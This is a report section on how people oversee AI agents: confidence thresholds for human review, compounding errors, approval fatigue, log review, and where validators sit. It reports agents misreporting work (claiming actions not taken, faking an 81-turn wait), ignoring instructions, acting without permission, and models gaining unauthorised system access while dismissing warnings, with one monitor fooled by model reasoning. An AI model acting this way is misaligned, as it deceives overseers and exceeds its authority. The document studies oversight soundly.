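An organisation can also start from the reliability it needs and work out how much review that takes. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI did this in *READY or Not* (2026) for 16 AI systems that audit medical records. One question was whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system produced a verdict and a confidence level for each of 750 cases. Cases with confidence below a cut-off would go to a clinician, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time.

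They chose each system's cut-off on half of the cases, aiming for 81% correct, five points above the 76% target. Then they tested that cut-off on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound, which allows for chance in the sample, was at least 76%.

| System | Accuracy without review | Cases sent to people | Cases wrong and unreviewed (calculated) | Qualified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
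| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | about 14% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | about 11% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | about 13% | Yes |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 0% | Only with full review |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | about 23% | No |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work because its confidence scores separated right verdicts from wrong ones less well. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five different confidence values, and no cut-off short of full review met the target. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% in the test, but its lower bound was 72.5%. Even clinicians who made no mistakes could not have brought it up to the target at that cut-off, because they would have seen so few of the cases.

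Some of these differences arise because the scores are coarse. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate and Qwen's confidence was more informative, yet Qwen sent 61.9% of its cases to people, while MiniMax sent 33.9%. The nearest cut-off available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points.

The results also depend heavily on the clinicians' accuracy, which Chatrath and colleagues assumed rather than measured. If clinicians were right 80% of the time instead of 90%, GPT-5.4 would have to send them 68.8% of cases. Overall reliability could not exceed 90% at any cut-off in this study, because no system's accepted verdicts were more accurate than the clinicians were assumed to be.

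Even with a qualified system such as GPT-5.5, about one case in seven would be wrong and go out unreviewed.

### Four decisions for a person

Where software can do much of the checking, people can concentrate on decisions that software can't make. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose this for research produced by AI. They cite OpenAI's release in October 2026 of 719 mathematics manuscripts, more than human referees could read in a reasonable time. In their framework, several independent tools test each claim, and an auditor, which may be another AI, compares what the tools tested with what the author wrote. A person decides at four points:

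1. Before the run, the person states the claims and what would count as success.
2. After the tools have run, the person reviews how the AI interpreted any ambiguous wording.
3. After the audit, the person decides what to do about each mismatch.
4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts and confirms the record of who decided what.

In a small trial, one claim was that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* of zero or more, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.368, so the system tested the claim with 0.37 as a rounded value and as an exact one. Two of the three tools proved the rounded reading and refuted the exact one, and the third couldn't settle either. Only the author could say which reading they meant.

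For large batches, Eigner and colleagues suggest directing people to claims where the tools give different results, the wording is ambiguous or the audit finds a serious mismatch. People would spend less time on claims that different kinds of tool have proved exactly as stated. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it is also a form of escalation. Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that if every tool misreads a claim in the same way, the claim "will look clean", and only a person who knows what the author meant will notice. Their own system carries this risk because one AI writes the instructions for all the tools and also performs the audit.

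They have tried the tools on only two claims, without the audit, and have not measured how often the framework finds mismatches or how much human time it takes. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample with a different model or a human reviewer. To estimate how many misread claims get through, that sample would have to include randomly chosen claims that look clean.

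## What changes when the AI acts over many steps?

So far the insurer's AI has made one decision per claim, and a validator could check it before the letter went out. An agent would handle the whole claim, which might take about 50 steps, including reading the form, looking up the policy, writing to the customer, ordering a plumber's report, booking the family a hotel, estimating the damage and sending the payment.

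Suppose the agent records the burst pipe as slow seepage at step 9. Because the policy excludes seepage, the agent skips the plumber's report and cancels the family's hotel. It then writes in its summary that it compared the damage with the policy and refused the claim. By the time a validator opens the file, the family has lost its room, and there is no plumber's report to expose the mistake. The later entries all agree with the misreading because the agent based them on it.

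### How errors accumulate

Suppose each step has the same chance, *p*, of an unflagged error, and that errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a run of *n* steps contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Chance of an unflagged error per step | Runs of 10 steps with an error | Runs of 50 steps | Runs of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% | 63% |
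| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% |

An error rate of 1% would be good for a single decision, and it is less than half the rate among the insurer's automatic decisions. But over 50 steps, it leaves at least one unflagged error in about 40% of runs. To keep that share below 5%, the agent could make no more than about one such error in 1,000 steps.

Independence means that an error at one step makes an error at the next step neither more nor less likely. Real agents' errors aren't independent, because a mistaken belief leads to further mistakes. Suppose the average stays at one error per 100 steps, but each original mistake causes four more. Only about 10% of 50-step runs would then contain any errors, with about five in each. The formula also counts errors that the agent later notices and repairs, so it overstates how many runs end badly.

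An agent's early mistake can affect many later steps. In 74 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues analysed, the agents reused the mistaken information. In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the original mistake came a median of 18% of the way through, and the visible failure came after a further two-thirds of the run. Something flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the mistake. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the mistaken information.

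Restoring a saved state doesn't always help either. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to analyse failed runs, and it judged that returning the agent to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, it judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for stopping, so the agent would have repeated the mistake. People have not yet checked a sample of these judgements, and failed runs alone don't show how often agents recover.

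Each step can look harmless. Wang and colleagues describe a run from another collection in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some files were. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

### From approving to supervising

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people oversee agents in ordinary use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could follow whole sessions in its programming agent, Claude Code. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that its customers had built, but it couldn't link those calls into sessions. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude classify the records and couldn't read the underlying data themselves.

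| | Newer users or simple tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Claude Code turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |
| Customers' tool calls with some human involvement | 87% (simplest tasks) | 67% (complex tasks) |

Under full auto-approval, the agent acts without asking for permission. A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops, and half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

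Anthropic thinks that experienced users are moving from approving each action to supervising the agent, letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions supports this reading, because users who had stopped paying attention would presumably interrupt less.

The same figures are also consistent with users checking the agent less carefully. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and many interruptions have nothing to do with errors. Across all users, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for similar reasons, they correct the agent or add context in only about 3% of turns. Anthropic counted interruptions but not the errors that users caught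 or missed, so it can't tell whether supervising works better than approving.

Other explanations are possible. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings steer new users towards approving actions. The most experienced users are also unusual. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when the study appeared had averaged about five a day.

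Human involvement is lower on complex tasks, where one might want more. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The figures of 87% and 67% are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Software is also easier to supervise than most work, since people can test it before they release it.

The agent's own questions make up for some of this. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. An agent that asks more on hard tasks can still miss the point where it needs help, as the models that Trinh and colleagues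 tested often did.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it "approval fatigue" when an agent asks permission so often that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

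Suppose a person reviews every step of a 50-step run and catches 13.6% of errors, and each step has a 1% chance of an unflagged error. The share of runs with an uncaught error falls only from 39% without review to 35% with it. A reviewer who caught 60% of errors would reduce the share to 18%, but would have to maintain that rate through 50 requests. Ordinary errors are probably harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command, so the real benefit may be even smaller.

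Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most manual approvals with automatic checks, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers' own files also weren't at risk, and people may be more careful when protecting their own work. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is low.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of those rejections must reflect preferences rather than errors, but they suggest that people engage more with plans than with repeated requests to run commands.

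These results also bear on the two interpretations of Anthropic's earlier study. If approvals catch so little, experienced users lose less than it seems by giving up approvals, though that doesn't mean they catch more by supervising.

### Reviewing an agent's work

A person who waits until the agent has finished has a long record to review. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people handle such records in three studies of 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

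In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks and could watch, correct or take over. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only half of the people affected noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items in a restaurant order when the basket held two, and the participant believed the log.

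The second study compared three ways of summarising finished work. When the agent's answer was wrong, people who saw a flowchart of its steps judged it correctly 39% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The designs came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. But people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked "reasonable". A summary of sensible steps can hide that the agent carried out one of them badly.

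For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. New participants judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
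| Correct answers rejected (calculated) | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People worked faster with the new interface but caught no more errors, and they felt surer of the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own record. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. Only 12 people took part, so any of these differences could be due to chance. The 54% catch rate is probably higher than it would be at work, where errors are usually rarer.

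A correct final answer can also hide a faulty method. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, describe their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead it used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result passed the laboratory's automatic check. The lead researcher discovered the shortcut only when the team reviewed how the agent had worked.

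Another error was even harder to see. An agent had to label the video frames in which a fly's leg was on the ground. Some programming languages number the first frame 0 and others number it 1. If an agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame. The program still runs without an error message, and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, can observe its work, can control it and can intervene in time. The first two conditions correspond roughly to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access. Developers tend to concentrate on intervention because a pause button is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done, but users need that account to know when to pause the agent.

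The length of the full record helps explain why people don't read it. In one example that Passi and Singh cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The log ran to 7,230 words, or about half an hour's reading. Watching the agents live is even harder because the reader has to keep up with them.

People can also steer the agent in advance with detailed instructions, but the laboratory found this difficult too. When instructions were sparse, the agent made its own assumptions. Adding detail risked doing the scientific work for the agent, and users shouldn't have to write out every step of a method. These observations come from one laboratory, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

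### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected failures on a much larger scale. They used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight communities on Reddit, a discussion site, for cases where an agent did delegated work in a way the user hadn't expected. They found 6,623 and sorted them into 23 categories, including these:

| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
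|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the agreed or expected plan | 11.5% |
| Reported actions that it had not taken | 10.3% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential action without asking | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

In one case, an agent reported that it had updated 15 files, and the user later found that it had missed one. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that acted without asking as about agents that asked too much. That may be because an unnecessary question is only a nuisance, so fewer people write about it. The table can't show how common each failure is, and people can't post about failures they never noticed.

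Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to each rate five categories of failure. Users tended to expect the categories they rated as more severe to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and noticeability was −0.61). Bypassing a security control and taking consequential actions without asking were among the failures rated both severe and hard to notice. If the ratings are accurate, users will mostly catch the least severe failures. But the ratings are opinions, and people who had experienced a failure rated it as less severe and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, so fear of the unfamiliar could explain part of the pattern.

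### Agents that explain away a warning

An agent may not escalate even when it comes across a warning. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found that the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and carried on instead of stopping to ask. Agents have also misjudged what they were authorised to do.

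Some models were partial exceptions. One stopped its attack after concluding that the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the test. Another could not abort the task and carried on. No person took part while the models worked, so they had nobody to ask for guidance. An organisation that relies on escalation has to give the agent a working way to stop and somebody who will answer.

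Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what had happened, but the models' explanations still misled people. In July the company, relying largely on the models' written reasoning, reported that they seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that this reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that it should not have relied on the models' statements alone. One of its monitoring systems would have missed the most serious incident because it took the model's reasoning as evidence that the surroundings were simulated.

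The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem in July 2026. Its technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), lists 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 test attempts, with no known real-world harm. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents used models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In both organisations' tests, the models worked without their usual safeguards on tasks that involved attacking computers, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often an office agent would do something similar.

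### Where validators can stand

If the insurer's agent takes 50 steps on each of 1,000 claims, a person who has to approve every step in a 40-hour week has less than three seconds per step. The insurer therefore has to choose which steps a validator sees.

Irreversible actions are an obvious choice because checking them afterwards is too late. Anthropic's study classified only 0.8% of customers' tool calls as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the insurer's agent would take 400 irreversible actions a week, and the validator would have six minutes for each. The insurer's real share would be higher, since nearly every claim ends in a letter or a payment. But the insurer could make some actions reversible by holding payments and cancellations until the end of the day, giving a supervisor time to veto them.

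The insurer should decide in advance which tools need approval, because an agent that misunderstands an action may also misjudge whether anyone can undo it. As with a single decision, the validator needs to see the photograph as well as the agent's reason for cancelling the hotel.

A validator can also check the agent's plan. Plans are short, people seem to read them, and correcting one can prevent many later errors. If errors are equally likely at every step of a 50-step run, the average error has affected 25 steps by the time somebody checks the final result. With a check every 10 steps, that falls to about five. Since Wang and colleagues found that the decisive mistakes tend to come early, the first checks are probably the most useful.

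Approving the plan once isn't enough, because agents often discover that information is missing only after they start work, and they may change course without reporting it. Software can compare the agent's actions with the approved plan and pause the run when they differ. If the insurer's plan requires a plumber's report for every water claim and the agent tries to skip it, the run pauses, and a validator sees the burst pipe before the agent cancels the hotel.

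At the end of the run, the validator should compare the result with records that the agent didn't write. The restaurant's basket would have shown that an item was missing, and a list of changed files would have shown that the agent hadn't updated one of them. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software provide such evidence automatically, for example as screenshots or short replays. One of their participants had already started reading the record of code changes instead of the agent's summary. For the insurer, the useful records are the photographs, the plumber's invoice and the bank's list of payments.

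Comparing results with independent records would not have caught the fruit fly error, because the agent's number was close to the true one. To find such errors, someone has to trace the method in a random sample of finished runs, including runs whose results look right. The laboratory could also give the agent a group of flies that move at very different speeds, so that using one fly for the whole group would probably produce a visibly wrong average.
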